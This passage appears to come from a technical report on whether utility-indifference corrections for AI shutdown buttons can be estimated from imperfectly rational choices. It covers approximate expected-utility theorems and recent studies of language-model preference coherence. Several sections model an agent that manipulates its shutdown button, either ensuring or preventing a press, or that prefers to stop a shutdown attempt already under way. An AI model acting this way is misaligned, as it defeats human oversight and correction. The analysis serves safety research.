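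For example, suppose an agent prefers working with good tools to working with poor ones, and has no preference between shutting down and working with either. The nearest complete preference ties shutting down with good tools and ranks both above poor tools. It differs from the original preference on just one menu, the choice between shutting down and poor tools. But if we add excellent tools as an option, shutting down ties with those instead. Designers therefore cannot treat the tie as evidence that the agent is indifferent.

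These distances depend only on the order of the options. One agent might assign utilities of 10, 9.9 and 0 to carrying on, pausing and shutting down, while another assigns 10, 0.1 and 0. The distance between their preferences is zero because they rank the options the same way. Even if designers recover an agent's ranking perfectly, their estimate of a utility difference can therefore be wrong by any amount.

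The exception is an expected utility maximizer's ranking of lotteries, as in the holiday example. Chambers and colleagues apply their convergence result to such agents, and Apesteguia and Ballester note that one can restrict the swaps index to expected utility preferences. The best-fitting preference then comes with an interval scale. But all the candidate preferences satisfy the independence axiom, so the scale is informative only if the agent comes close to satisfying that axiom too.

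## Approximate representation theorems: when nearly obeying an axiom is enough

An agent whose preferences contain no cycles may still lack the utilities that an indifference correction needs. Its ranking of lotteries must also satisfy the independence axiom, and people's rankings often do not. Approximate representation theorems bound how far such rankings are from ones that satisfy the axiom exactly.

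### Functions that are almost additive

The idea comes from pure mathematics. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability*, Stanisław Ulam asked in 1940 whether a function that almost satisfies a certain kind of equation must be close to one that satisfies it exactly. A year later, Donald Hyers proved that this is true of Cauchy's equation, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Suppose that for all x and y,

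|f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ε.

Then exactly one function a satisfies Cauchy's equation and stays within ε of f everywhere.

For example, suppose a shop sells rice at $3 a kilo and rounds every bill to the nearest dollar. Splitting a purchase in two can change the total by up to $1, so the bills are additive to within ε = 1. Hyers's theorem guarantees an exactly additive price within $1 of every bill. That price is the unrounded one, which is never more than 50 cents from the bill.

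The proof finds the additive function by doubling. Setting y = x and dividing by 2 shows that f(2x)/2 is within ε/2 of f(x). Doing the same at 2x shows that f(4x)/4 is within ε/4 of f(2x)/2, and so on. The steps add up to at most

ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε,

so the sequence f(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ settles on a limit, a(x), within ε of f(x). The limit is exactly additive because the error in the equation is still at most ε at 2ⁿx and 2ⁿy, and dividing by 2ⁿ shrinks it to nothing. In the shop, 0.3 kilos costs $1. The bill for 2.4 kilos, divided by 8, is $0.875, and the bill for 9.6 kilos, divided by 32, is $0.906. The limit is $0.90.

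Anderson (1986), in *"Almost" implies "near"*, proved a general version of the principle for properties that can be stated in a particular formal language. To use it, one also needs to know how close an object that almost satisfies a property is to one that satisfies it exactly.

### A repair to Allais's paradox

*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, by the economists Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique, applies the principle to preferences. They begin with another version of Allais's paradox:

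| Lottery | Prize |
|---|---|
| A | 80% chance of $4,000 |
| B | $3,000 for certain |
| C | 20% chance of $4,000 |
| D | 25% chance of $3,000 |

Most people prefer B to A but C to D, which violates independence. C is a one-in-four chance of playing A, and D is a one-in-four chance of getting B, so independence requires anyone who prefers B to A to prefer D to C.

Cumulative prospect theory can reproduce this pattern by replacing probabilities with distorted weights. With the estimates that Chambers and Echenique use, an 80% chance has a weight of about 0.70 and a 25% chance a weight of about 0.29. They point out that an agent with these weights would prefer D to C if D offered a 27% chance of $3,000 instead of 25%. A shift of 0.02 in the mixing probability therefore removes the violation.

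The shift is small because the agent barely prefers C to D. It measures how close that choice was to a tie, and the underlying distortion may be larger. Chambers and Echenique say that the figure applies only to these four lotteries. Their theorems need a bound that holds for every mixture.

### Compound lotteries that almost reduce

In the holiday example, the utility of Bangkok was the chance of the best holiday in an equally good best-or-worst gamble. One can value every lottery p in this way, and the result is a utility function u(p) that runs from 0 to 1. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts. Chambers and Echenique's relaxed axiom on compound lotteries allows a small error. For any lotteries p and q and any mixing probability λ,

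|u(λp + (1 − λ)q) − λu(p) − (1 − λ)u(q)| < ε.

Suppose Bangkok is worth 0.75. A coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, the worst holiday, should then be worth 0.375. If the agent treats the coin toss as equal to a 36% chance of Cardiff, the error is 0.015, which is within the axiom's tolerance of ε = 0.02.

For the prospect theory agent, ε must be larger than 0.02. The agent considers $3,000 as good as a 93.7% chance of $4,000, so a quarter chance of $3,000 should be worth 0.234. But the agent's probability weights make it worth only 0.198. This mixture alone requires ε to be above 0.036.

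Theorem 1 assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that the best and worst lotteries are certain outcomes, and that the agent always prefers a higher chance of the best outcome over the worst. If the relaxed axiom also holds, there is an expected utility function ℓ such that

|u(p) − ℓ(p)| < (k − 1)ε

for every lottery p with k possible outcomes, where k is at least 2. The two functions agree exactly on certain outcomes, and this makes ℓ unique. It is also the function that designers would calculate if they measured the utility of each outcome by the holiday method and then took averages. The theorem therefore bounds the error from averaging.

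As a partial converse, if u and ℓ are within ε of each other everywhere, the preferences satisfy the relaxed axiom with 4ε in place of ε. So if an agent breaks the axiom by 0.04 on some mixture, u and ℓ differ by at least 0.01 somewhere.

The proof of Theorem 1 removes one outcome from the lottery at a time. Each removal can add ε to the error, so the nine removals needed for a lottery with ten outcomes can add 9ε. Splitting the lottery in half, and then splitting each part again until only single outcomes remain, gives a smaller bound. Each round of splitting adds at most ε, and ten outcomes need four rounds, so the total added is at most 4ε.

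Dilworth, Howard and Roberts (2002), in *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants*, found the smallest possible constants for a one-sided inequality of this type. Applying their result in both directions gives a bound of 3.4ε for ten outcomes, compared with 9ε from Theorem 1. For 51 outcomes it gives about 5.7ε, compared with 50ε.

These figures assume equally likely outcomes, which are the worst case. If one of ten outcomes has a 90% chance and the others share the rest equally, the same formula gives only 1.3ε.

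### Relaxing independence itself

Chambers and Echenique's second theorem relaxes the independence axiom directly. Suppose the agent is indifferent between p and q. Under exact independence, it is still indifferent after mixing each of them with a third lottery r in the same proportion. The relaxed axiom lets the proportions differ slightly. For any α, there must be some α′ within ε of α such that the agent is indifferent between

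αp + (1 − α)r and α′q + (1 − α′)r.

Theorem 2 again provides a utility function u for the agent's preferences and an expected utility function ℓ, but with a weaker bound. With d + 1 possible outcomes, u and ℓ differ by less than (d + 1)²ε. Chambers and Echenique leave open whether a converse holds. The proof also assumes that a higher chance of the best outcome is always better, though this is not among the theorem's stated conditions.

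Under the other conditions of Theorem 1, a short argument improves the bound. Suppose we replace the two lotteries in a mixture, one at a time, with the best-or-worst gambles that match them. Each replacement moves the mixing probability by less than ε, so together they change the mixture's value by less than 2ε. Relaxed independence at ε therefore implies the relaxed axiom on compound lotteries at 2ε, and Theorem 1 then gives a bound of 2(k − 1)ε. For ten outcomes, the bound is 18ε instead of 100ε.

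The table compares the guarantees for a single lottery at ε = 0.02. Since u and ℓ both lie between 0 and 1, a guarantee of 1 or more is worthless.

| Outcomes | Compound lotteries, Theorem 1 | Compound lotteries, best constants | Independence, Theorem 2 | Independence, best constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 |
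| 51 | 1 | 0.11 | 52 | 0.23 |

Relaxed independence allows no error when the third lottery r is q itself. The second mixture is then just q, whatever α′ is, so an agent that is indifferent between p and q must also be indifferent between q and any mixture of the two.

The prospect theory agent fails this test, so it violates relaxed independence however large ε is. It is indifferent between lottery A and about $2,070 for certain, and values each as highly as an 80% chance of $4,000, but it values a coin toss between them only as highly as a 78% chance of $4,000. Chambers and Echenique nevertheless use this agent to motivate their theorems.

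### Payoffs that depend on unknown states

Many real choices, unlike lotteries, don't come with stated probabilities. In a second group of results, an option pays an amount in each of several possible states of the world, such as 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and the agent has to judge how likely each state is. The payments are in units of utility, or in money if the agent is risk-neutral. One can value an option by the guaranteed payment that the agent considers equally good.

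If an agent has consistent probabilities for the states, an option that combines half the payoff of each of two others is worth exactly the average of their values. Chambers and Echenique prove that if the agent's valuation of such a combination is always within ε of the average, then some set of probabilities gives every option an expected payoff within 2ε of the agent's own valuation. This bound is the same for any number of states.

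This proof uses Hyers's doubling. Payments have no upper limit, so one can keep doubling the stakes and dividing by the same factor until the errors vanish. One cannot double the probabilities in a lottery, because they have to add up to 1, which is why the bounds for lotteries grow with the number of outcomes.

Doubling also shows which agents the result excludes. An agent with maxmin preferences considers a range of probabilities and values each option by the worst of them. Suppose it thinks the chance of rain is between 30% and 70%:

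| Stakes | Paid only if it rains | Paid only if it stays dry | Half of each | Gap from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 500 | 200 |

The agent likes to hedge, since holding half of each option removes the uncertainty. The gap grows in proportion to the stakes, so no fixed ε bounds it.

A fixed bound is possible if the departures shrink as the stakes rise. Chambers and Echenique give two examples from the "smooth ambiguity" model, one in which the agent dislikes unknown probabilities and one in which it likes them. In both, expected utility stays within one unit of the agent's valuation, whatever the stakes.

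An agent that discounts exponentially keeps the same preference between two dated rewards when both are postponed equally. If such delays change an agent's trade-offs by a factor of at most 1 + ε, some exponential discount curve matches its discounting at every date to within a factor of about 1 + ε. When ε = 0.02, the curve is off by at most about 2%, even for rewards in the distant future.

### Applying the bounds to a correction

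Chambers and Echenique do not discuss shutdown, so the figures that follow are calculations from their theorems. If designers calculate both of the correction's expected utilities by averaging the utilities of outcomes received with certainty, each can be wrong by as much as the guarantee for its lottery. In the worst case the errors have opposite signs, so the two guarantees add.

Suppose that carrying on and being shut down each have ten possible outcomes. At ε = 0.02, Theorem 1 allows each term to be off by 0.18 and the correction by 0.36. With the best constants, the correction can be off by about 0.14. In the running example, the largest tolerable error in the correction was 0.25. If the worst and best outcomes are ten units apart, that is 0.025 on the scale from 0 to 1, so even the better guarantee is more than five times too large. ε would have to be below 0.004 to bring it down to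 0.025.

The requirement is easier to meet if shutdown has only one possible outcome. The two functions agree on any outcome that is certain, so the shutdown term contributes no error. In that case, if carrying on has just two possible outcomes, ε = 0.02 guarantees an error below 0.02, which is within the tolerance.

All of these figures are worst-case bounds on the correction error. The error reaches its bound only if the agent makes the largest permitted mistake in the same direction at every split of the lottery. If the agent's mistakes partly cancel, the error could be many times smaller. A bound of 0.36 is therefore no reason to expect an error of 0.36, and the correction may still be accurate when the bound is too large to be useful.

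The ceilings depend on knowing an ε that covers every possible mixture. An experiment can test only some mixtures, so the largest violation it finds is a lower limit on ε. If 100 tested mixtures show no violation above 0.02, the next could still show one of 0.05.

The press itself adds another source of error, because an agent deciding whether to manipulate it is choosing between mixtures of being shut down and carrying on. Suppose the correction makes the two exactly equal in value. Under the relaxed axiom on compound lotteries, a mixture of them can still be worth up to ε more or less than either. Two mixtures can therefore differ by up to 2ε, and the agent might manipulate whenever it loses less than that by doing so. In the running example the loss was 0.1 of a unit, or 0.01 of the full scale, so ε would have to be 0.005 or less to rule out manipulation.

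The prospect theory agent shows how this could happen. It may value carrying on and being shut down each as much as an 80% chance of the best outcome, but value a 50% chance of a press only as much as a 78% chance of that outcome. It would then gain almost 0.2 of a unit by either ensuring a press or preventing one, which is nearly twice the cost of manipulation in the running example.

An agent that satisfies relaxed independence would not have this problem, because it is indifferent between two equally good prospects and any mixture of them. An exact balance therefore removes its interest in the button. This property may matter more for a correction than the size of ε, and designers could test it separately by offering the agent mixtures of options it finds equally good.

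### Agents outside the theorems

The theorems relax only one axiom, so preferences over lotteries must still be exactly complete, transitive and continuous. An agent with even one cycle, however weak, has no utility function u, so there is nothing for ℓ to be close to. The theorems also don't cover an agent that ranks its goals in strict order of priority, because such an agent violates continuity.

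The theorems also assume fixed preferences, so they apply to a noisy agent's majority preferences, and only if those are transitive. For example, the project agent from the comparison of the two scales usually picks the lottery with the higher expected utility. Its majority preferences therefore satisfy the axioms exactly, and u and ℓ are identical, but it still picks the worse option in a large share of its choices.

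Noise also makes ε hard to measure. Locating one even split to within 2.5 percentage points took about 1,600 choices for that agent, and testing one compound lottery requires three even splits. If each had an independent error of that size, the combined error could hide a violation of 0.02 or make one appear where none exists.

### Relaxing the conditions for a best choice

A different line of work starts with the choices that an expected utility maximizer would make and measures how far the actual choices are from them. In three large experiments, people divided points between two accounts, knowing that a random draw would pay out one of the accounts with equal probability. Each person did this 25 times at different prices. Someone who dislikes risk and maximizes expected utility should choose amounts x₁ and x₂ such that

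μ₁u′(x₁) / μ₂u′(x₂) = p₁/p₂,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the probabilities of the two accounts, p₁ and p₂ are the prices, and u′ is the utility of one more point. One consequence is that the person never puts more points in the more expensive account.

In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (working paper 2021, journal version 2023), Echenique, Imai and Saito measure how much this equation must be distorted to fit all of a person's choices. They allow the person's beliefs about the odds to change from one choice to the next, as long as the relative odds are never wrong by more than a factor of 1 + e. The person's score is the smallest e that fits all the choices. Distorting the prices or the utilities instead gives the same score, so one can't tell from the data which of the three is distorted.

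The scores were high. Among the 3,719 people left after excluding the five who fitted expected utility exactly, the median was between 2.1 and 2.7 in each experiment. At the middle figure of 2.5, fitting a person's choices requires assuming beliefs about a fair draw that are as far from 50% as 22% or 78%. But the score depends on the worst choice, so it can overstate how inconsistent someone usually is. In one experiment, 172 people had the same score, 3.59, because of their choices at one set of prices, where one account cost 4.6 times as much as the other.

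Echenique and colleagues also find that people with a perfect score on Afriat's efficiency index, one of the measures of cycles, vary widely on this one.

De Clippel and Rozen independently developed a similar index in *Relaxed Optimization* (2020; journal version 2023). For expected utility with risk aversion, their score is e/(1 + e), so an e of 2.5 becomes 0.71. They interpret it in terms of money. Suppose a shopper chooses perfectly but misperceives prices. A trader can buy goods from the shopper at the misperceived prices, exchange them on the market and sell the proceeds back to the shopper, turning $1 into as much as $(1 + e), or $3.50 when e is 2.5.

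Their index works for any class of utility functions, so they can ask which assumption fails. For the 1,182 people in one of the three experiments, most of the departure from expected utility was also a departure from a much weaker assumption, that people maximize some utility function over lotteries, which need not satisfy independence. With two equally likely accounts, this means caring about the amounts but not which account holds them. However, de Clippel and Rozen find that the experiment is poorly suited to separating the two assumptions, and recommend varying the probabilities.

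For a correction, these indices have one advantage over Chambers and Echenique's theorems, because they apply to any finite set of choices between budgets, including choices that form cycles. But they measure distance in odds or prices, and do not bound the error in a utility. We can roughly convert this distance into an error in utility by supposing that an agent's beliefs shift as much between measurement and action as between choices in the experiment. With e = 2.5, the value of an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes could then be wrong by 0.28 on the scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the error within 0.025 would require e to be about 0.1 or less.

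### Relaxing transitivity and independence together

The two indices already relax both axioms in one sense, because a large enough e fits any data, including data with cycles, violations of independence or both. But each index combines the two kinds of failure in one number and requires options with prices. Echenique and colleagues' version also assumes risk aversion, which de Clippel and Rozen avoid by working with misperceived prices. None of these results, and neither of Chambers and Echenique's theorems for lotteries, bounds how far a general preference over lotteries can be from expected utility when it both has cycles and violates independence.

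For choice probabilities, transitivity has a stronger numerical counterpart that is easy to relax. In the logistic model, the odds of picking a over b equal the odds of a over x multiplied by the odds of x over b, a relation called Sincov's equation. *Richard's inequality, Cauchy-Schwarz's inequality and approximate solutions of Sincov's equation* (2019) proves that if the error in this equation is bounded but the function is unbounded, the equation must hold exactly. But an agent with finitely many options and no certain choices has bounded odds, and bounded functions can violate the equation.

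Log-odds are easier to work with. Let Y(p,q) be the log-odds of picking p over q, and suppose that |Y(p,q) + Y(q,r) + Y(r,p)| ≤ c for any three lotteries p, q and r. If we fix a reference lottery w and define u(p) = Y(p,w), then applying this bound to p, q and w shows that Y(p,q) is within c of u(p) − u(q).

This makes a joint result possible. Suppose that the value u of any mixture of two lotteries is also within ε of the average of their values. By the same splitting argument as before, some expected utility function ℓ is within κε of u, where κ is Dilworth and colleagues' constant for the number of outcomes. Combining the two steps,

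|Y(p,q) − (ℓ(p) − ℓ(q))| ≤ c + 2κε.

The first term allows for cycles and the second for violations of independence. Neither has to be zero, and the agent's choices can be noisy.

But this result assumes that utility differences measured by choice frequencies are nearly linear in probability, which is a strong condition. The project agent has no cycles, so c is zero. Its log-odds put success 2 above failure, so linearity would put a coin toss between them 1 above failure. The agent picks the coin toss over failure only 56% of the time, which puts it 0.24 above, so ε is at least 0.76. For three outcomes κ is 1.67, so the guarantee is 2.5 or worse, which is more than the distance from failure to success.

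## Whether one utility function fits what language models choose

Since 2025, several research groups have fitted the choice models described so far to the choices of language models, or tested the conditions those choice models imply. Their findings seem to conflict. Some groups report that one utility function predicts more than 90% of a language model's choices, while others reject the idea that a single utility function plus noise could have produced them.

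### Five hundred outcomes on one scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models, 18 of which had public weights. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and showed them to the models two at a time. The prompt described the two options as observations about the state of the world and asked which implied state the model would prefer. The models were allowed to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question ten times in each order and combined the twenty answers into one choice probability.

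Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so an algorithm selected which pairs to compare, favouring those whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. The statistical model was Thurstone's, with independent impressions and a separate mean and variance for each outcome, where the mean serves as the outcome's utility. This model is a moderate utility model, so it can violate strong transitivity but can't produce a cycle.

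A single utility function fitted the choices of more capable models better. GPT-4o's utilities predicted the majority choice in 92% of pairs held out from the fitting, compared with 50% for random guessing. The share of sampled triples that formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict each outcome's utility from a model's internal activations. The probes did better on larger models, and on the largest they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

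The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings of the question, different option labels and prompts full of unrelated software logs. But a correction depends on differences between utilities, and a high correlation doesn't ensure that these match closely. If two sets of utilities each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, they typically differ by 0.14 on the utility of one outcome and by 0.2 on the difference between two. Mazeika and colleagues describe utilities from about −3 to 3. On this scale, the running example's tolerance for a correction error, 2.5% of the range from worst to best, would be 0.15.

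The prompt presents each option as news about the world, not as something the model can bring about. News that the model has stopped an attempt to shut it down implies that somebody made the attempt. A model could give that news a low utility because the attempt itself is bad news, and still prefer to stop an attempt that was already under way.

### Whether a lottery is worth its average

Both terms of an indifference correction are expected utilities, so the lottery test is the most relevant of these tests. Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, as they did for other options, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. They repeated the test with lotteries whose probabilities the model had to judge. For example,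 the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal a probability-weighted average over the possible candidates.

The gap shrank as models became more capable. For lotteries with stated probabilities, the mean absolute gap fell from around 1 for the weakest models to between 0.3 and 0.4 for the strongest, judging from the published charts. The scale is about six units long, so the strongest models' gap is 5% to 7% of the range, at least twice the tolerance in the running example.

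This figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. Estimation error in the utilities adds to the gap, so even a model that follows expected utility perfectly would show a gap. The gap can also look small just because the prizes are close together in utility. If two prizes are 0.7 apart, a model that values every coin toss between them as highly as the better prize has a gap of only 0.35.

The test also assumes that the scale from choice frequencies agrees with the scale from lotteries. The project agent's two scales differ, so it would fail the test, with a gap of 38% of the range for a coin toss between success and failure, even though its majority choices maximize expected utility. A gap could therefore mean that a model violates independence, or only that its two scales differ. Questions aimed at each axiom, like those of Tak and colleagues, are better at distinguishing these explanations.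 Either way, a designer who puts Thurstone utilities into the correction formula will get the wrong correction.

### Better versions of the same outcome

Held-out pairs come from the same list of outcomes as the pairs used for fitting. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) instead tested whether preferences extend to new versions of an outcome. They took outcomes from the same list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven tiers. In one ladder, shown on the paper's website, the original outcome is that a person is happy for ten minutes. The bottom tier is a faint flicker of contentment, and the top tier is the most intense happiness of the person's life. They started with 146 ladders and kept the 100 that passed three checks by GPT-5.5, one of which was whether it put all seven tiers in the intended order.

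When choosing between two tiers of the same ladder, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers then compared every tier with 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, its probability of picking the tier should never fall as the tier improves. Only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this condition.

GLM-4.5 Hybrid produced one failure when the fixed alternative was saving an alligator's life. It chose the person's happiness over the alligator less often when the person was happy than when they were mildly happy, and it chose the top tier of happiness less often than the tier below.

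The table gives the share of sequences that never fell, for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

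Reasoning helped five of the six models. Size predicted the results less reliably, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both columns. This counts against the claim that coherence grows with scale, but Ajayi and colleagues point out that companies often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

These failures are evidence against random utility models and moderate transitivity as well as Fechnerian models. Suppose a language model always picks the better of two tiers when it compares them directly. Under a random utility model, every ranking then puts the better tier above the worse one. Any ranking that puts the worse tier above the alligator also puts the better tier above the alligator, so improving the tier can't lower its probability of being chosen over the alligator. Moderate transitivity has the same implication. If the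 language model sometimes picks the worse tier, a random utility model allows a drop, but only as large as the probability of that mistake. Accuracy on the direct comparisons was 97.3%, which leaves little room for large drops.

It is less clear whether the observed drops were large. A sequence fails the test if it contains any drop, and sampling can cause one. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a coherent sequence with the probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. If each frequency came from 20 independent choices, an agent with exactly these probabilities would fail more than half the time. But the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time to the same prompt, and they report that most choice probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Sampling is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. More likely, the wording of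 a particular tier shifts the model's answer in a repeatable way.

The overall trend was strong despite the reversals. For each sequence, Ajayi and colleagues found the best-fitting curve that moves in only one direction, and on average it explained 93% of the variation. Knowing the tier also helped predict held-out choices. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a prediction formula gives a higher score to a case in which the model picked the tier than to one in which it didn't. The AUC averaged 91.8%, compared with 66.4% after shuffling the tiers.

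Models without reasoning did worst on personal freedom, where 38% of sequences passed, and best on life and species, where 68% passed. But only three ladders cover personal freedom and four cover life and species, compared with 29 for American politics.

Comparing each step of a ladder with a fixed alternative resembles comparing a task that becomes more valuable with a shutdown option whose value stays the same. The correction should therefore grow at every step, but designers who estimated it from choices like these would sometimes find it shrinking.

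### Several orderings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested strong transitivity directly. Seven models with public weights did four tasks, comparing every possible pair of 50 items in each. Two tasks had correct answers: picking the American city with more people and picking the isotope with the longer half-life. The other two were picking the funnier joke and picking the person a runaway car should sacrifice.

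Their measure is the average shortfall from strong transitivity. They order the items by how often each wins across all its comparisons, and take every triple in which a ranks above b and b above c. A triple's shortfall is the amount by which P(a,c) falls below the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c), or zero if it doesn't. They then simulate the average shortfall that sampling alone would cause if each choice probability depended only on the gap between the two items' scores. The simulation doesn't assume a particular curve relating the gap to the probability.

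The shortfall was too large for this explanation to account for in nearly every combination of model and task. To rule out wording and position as causes, the researchers repeated the test within a single prompt and a single order of presentation. Strong transitivity then failed at the 1% significance level in all 28 combinations. In one triple, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

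Chawla and colleagues describe this as a rejection of random utility models, but they use the name only for models with one set of scores plus independent noise that has the same distribution for every item. Their results don't reject random utility in the wider sense of a probability distribution over rankings, and the model they propose instead is itself a random utility model in that sense.

Chawla and colleagues state that every Thurstone model satisfies strong transitivity. This is true if all impressions have equal variance, but an earlier example showed that it can fail when the variances differ. Violations of strong transitivity therefore don't refute the model of Mazeika and colleagues, although a true cycle like the one in the athlete example would. The violations also don't show that an agent has more than one ordering, since they can occur when some pairs of options are harder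 to compare than others, as in the rectangle example. Chawla and colleagues mention correlated noise and comparisons on several dimensions as possible explanations, but pursue only the idea that each language model has several orderings.

In their mixture model, the agent first draws a component k and then picks i over j with probability

αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × 1/(1 + e^−(θₖ(i) − θₖ(j))).

Here θₖ(i) is the utility of item i in that component, and αₖ is the probability of ignoring the utilities and tossing a coin. Both the logistic choice and the coin toss are equivalent to drawing a ranking at random, so the whole mixture counts as a random utility model in the wider sense.

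The table shows the effective number of components, which would be 3 if the agent drew three components equally often. Asterisks mark estimates where the fitting algorithm converged poorly.

| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
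| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

In 19 of the 28 combinations, the model needed clearly more than one component, and mixtures often predicted held-out choices better than a single logistic model. But in the other nine, the method found about one component even though strong transitivity had failed there too, so something other than a mixture must explain those failures.

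The components are not necessarily competing values. OLMo 3 has nearly five components for city populations, even though that question has a correct answer. The model might draw on different pieces of incomplete information on different occasions, or some pairs of cities might be harder for it to compare. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four components well but was less reliable with five, so the highest counts are the least certain.

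If the components are real, a correction based on pooled choice frequencies may suit none of them, just as the average correction suits neither the pro-work function nor the pro-shutdown function.

### Ranking moral violations

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the same two explanations for moral choices, one order with errors and a mixture of orders. The researchers showed five models pairs of short stories, each about a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm, and asked which violation was worse. The stories came in six blocks of differing severity, and each block was shown in two presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. The researchers took the choice probabilities from the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, so there was no sampling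 error.

They tested three conditions. The first is weak transitivity, which requires a single order that the model follows at least half the time for every pair. The second raises that threshold to 90%. The third is random utility in the wider sense.

| System | Sets | One order, at least 50% | One order, at least 90% | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 12 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
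| Grok, Llama 4 and Gemini | 36 | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

All three of the random utility passes in the third row were Grok's. No system met any of the conditions in all 12 sets.

The models' choices are far more orderly than chance would produce. They met the weakest condition in 36 of 60 sets. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided the majority in each pair, only about one set in 400 would be free of cycles.

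Fewer sets fit a mixture of many orders than fit a single order, which is possible because weak transitivity doesn't imply random utility. GPT-5.2 met the 90% condition in six sets and the random utility condition in only five, so at least one very decisive set failed the random utility condition. An agent that always picks a over b and b over c, but picks a over c only 95% of the time, would fail this condition because P(a,b), P(b,c) and P(c,a) add up to 2.05, above the triangle inequality's limit of 2. Such a failure is too small to matter much, but the counts don't distinguish it from a large one.

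The order of presentation had a larger effect. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 blocks. In one block, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged all 12 sets for each model. After averaging, four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and random utility, and their rankings were almost identical. Gemini satisfied random utility on average but not in any of its 12 individual sets. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match any of the model's individual sets.

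Averaging itself makes choices look more orderly. If every set fits a random utility model, so does the average, because a mixture of distributions over rankings is another distribution over rankings. If the sets violate the model's conditions in different directions, the violations tend to cancel.

Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging over the two orders. They argue that a model that always picks "A" is expressing indifference when it has to choose, and show that averaging improves the fit on held-out pairs in many models. Indifference could explain much of Grok's behaviour, because a nearly indifferent model that tends to pick the first option would reverse most of its ranking when the options swap places. This explanation also fits Buchanan and Foster's finding that position mattered most between equally good portfolios.

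Even so, a corrected agent acts on one presentation at a time, and may interfere with its button if that option happens to come first.

All of the first-token answers came before any reasoning. Reasoning raised coherence in most of the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested, so the systems that gave first-token answers might choose more coherently if they could reason first.

### How accurate predictions and broken transitivity fit together

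In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the Thurstone fitting with seven newer models. They fitted utilities separately for four kinds of outcome. Three were lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case.

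High accuracy of this kind is compatible with large errors in utility differences, because most pairs of outcomes are far apart in utility. For example, an agent might have many outcomes whose utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Something about each comparison shifts the difference it perceives by 0.6 in a random direction, and the agent picks whichever option then seems better. It can pick the worse option only if the two are less than 0.6 apart. Only 11.6% of pairs are that close, and in half of those the shift favours the better option, so the underlying utilities predict 94.2% of the agent's choices. Its choices form a cycle in only about 0.5% of triples, and *Utility Engineering* reports a similar figure, under 1%, for the largest models.

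Yet this agent misjudges every utility difference by 0.6, more than twice the tolerance of 0.25 in the running example. Its accuracy would have to rise to about 97.5% to bring the error down to 0.25. Even then, the errors would be concentrated among options of similar value, such as a press and no press, which an exact correction makes equal in value.

A statistical test of transitivity has the opposite weakness. With many thousands of choices, it can detect violations too small to affect a correction, and a low p-value doesn't give their size. The results are therefore compatible, since a fitted utility function can be right about almost every pair of dissimilar outcomes even if no single scale accounts for the exact probabilities.

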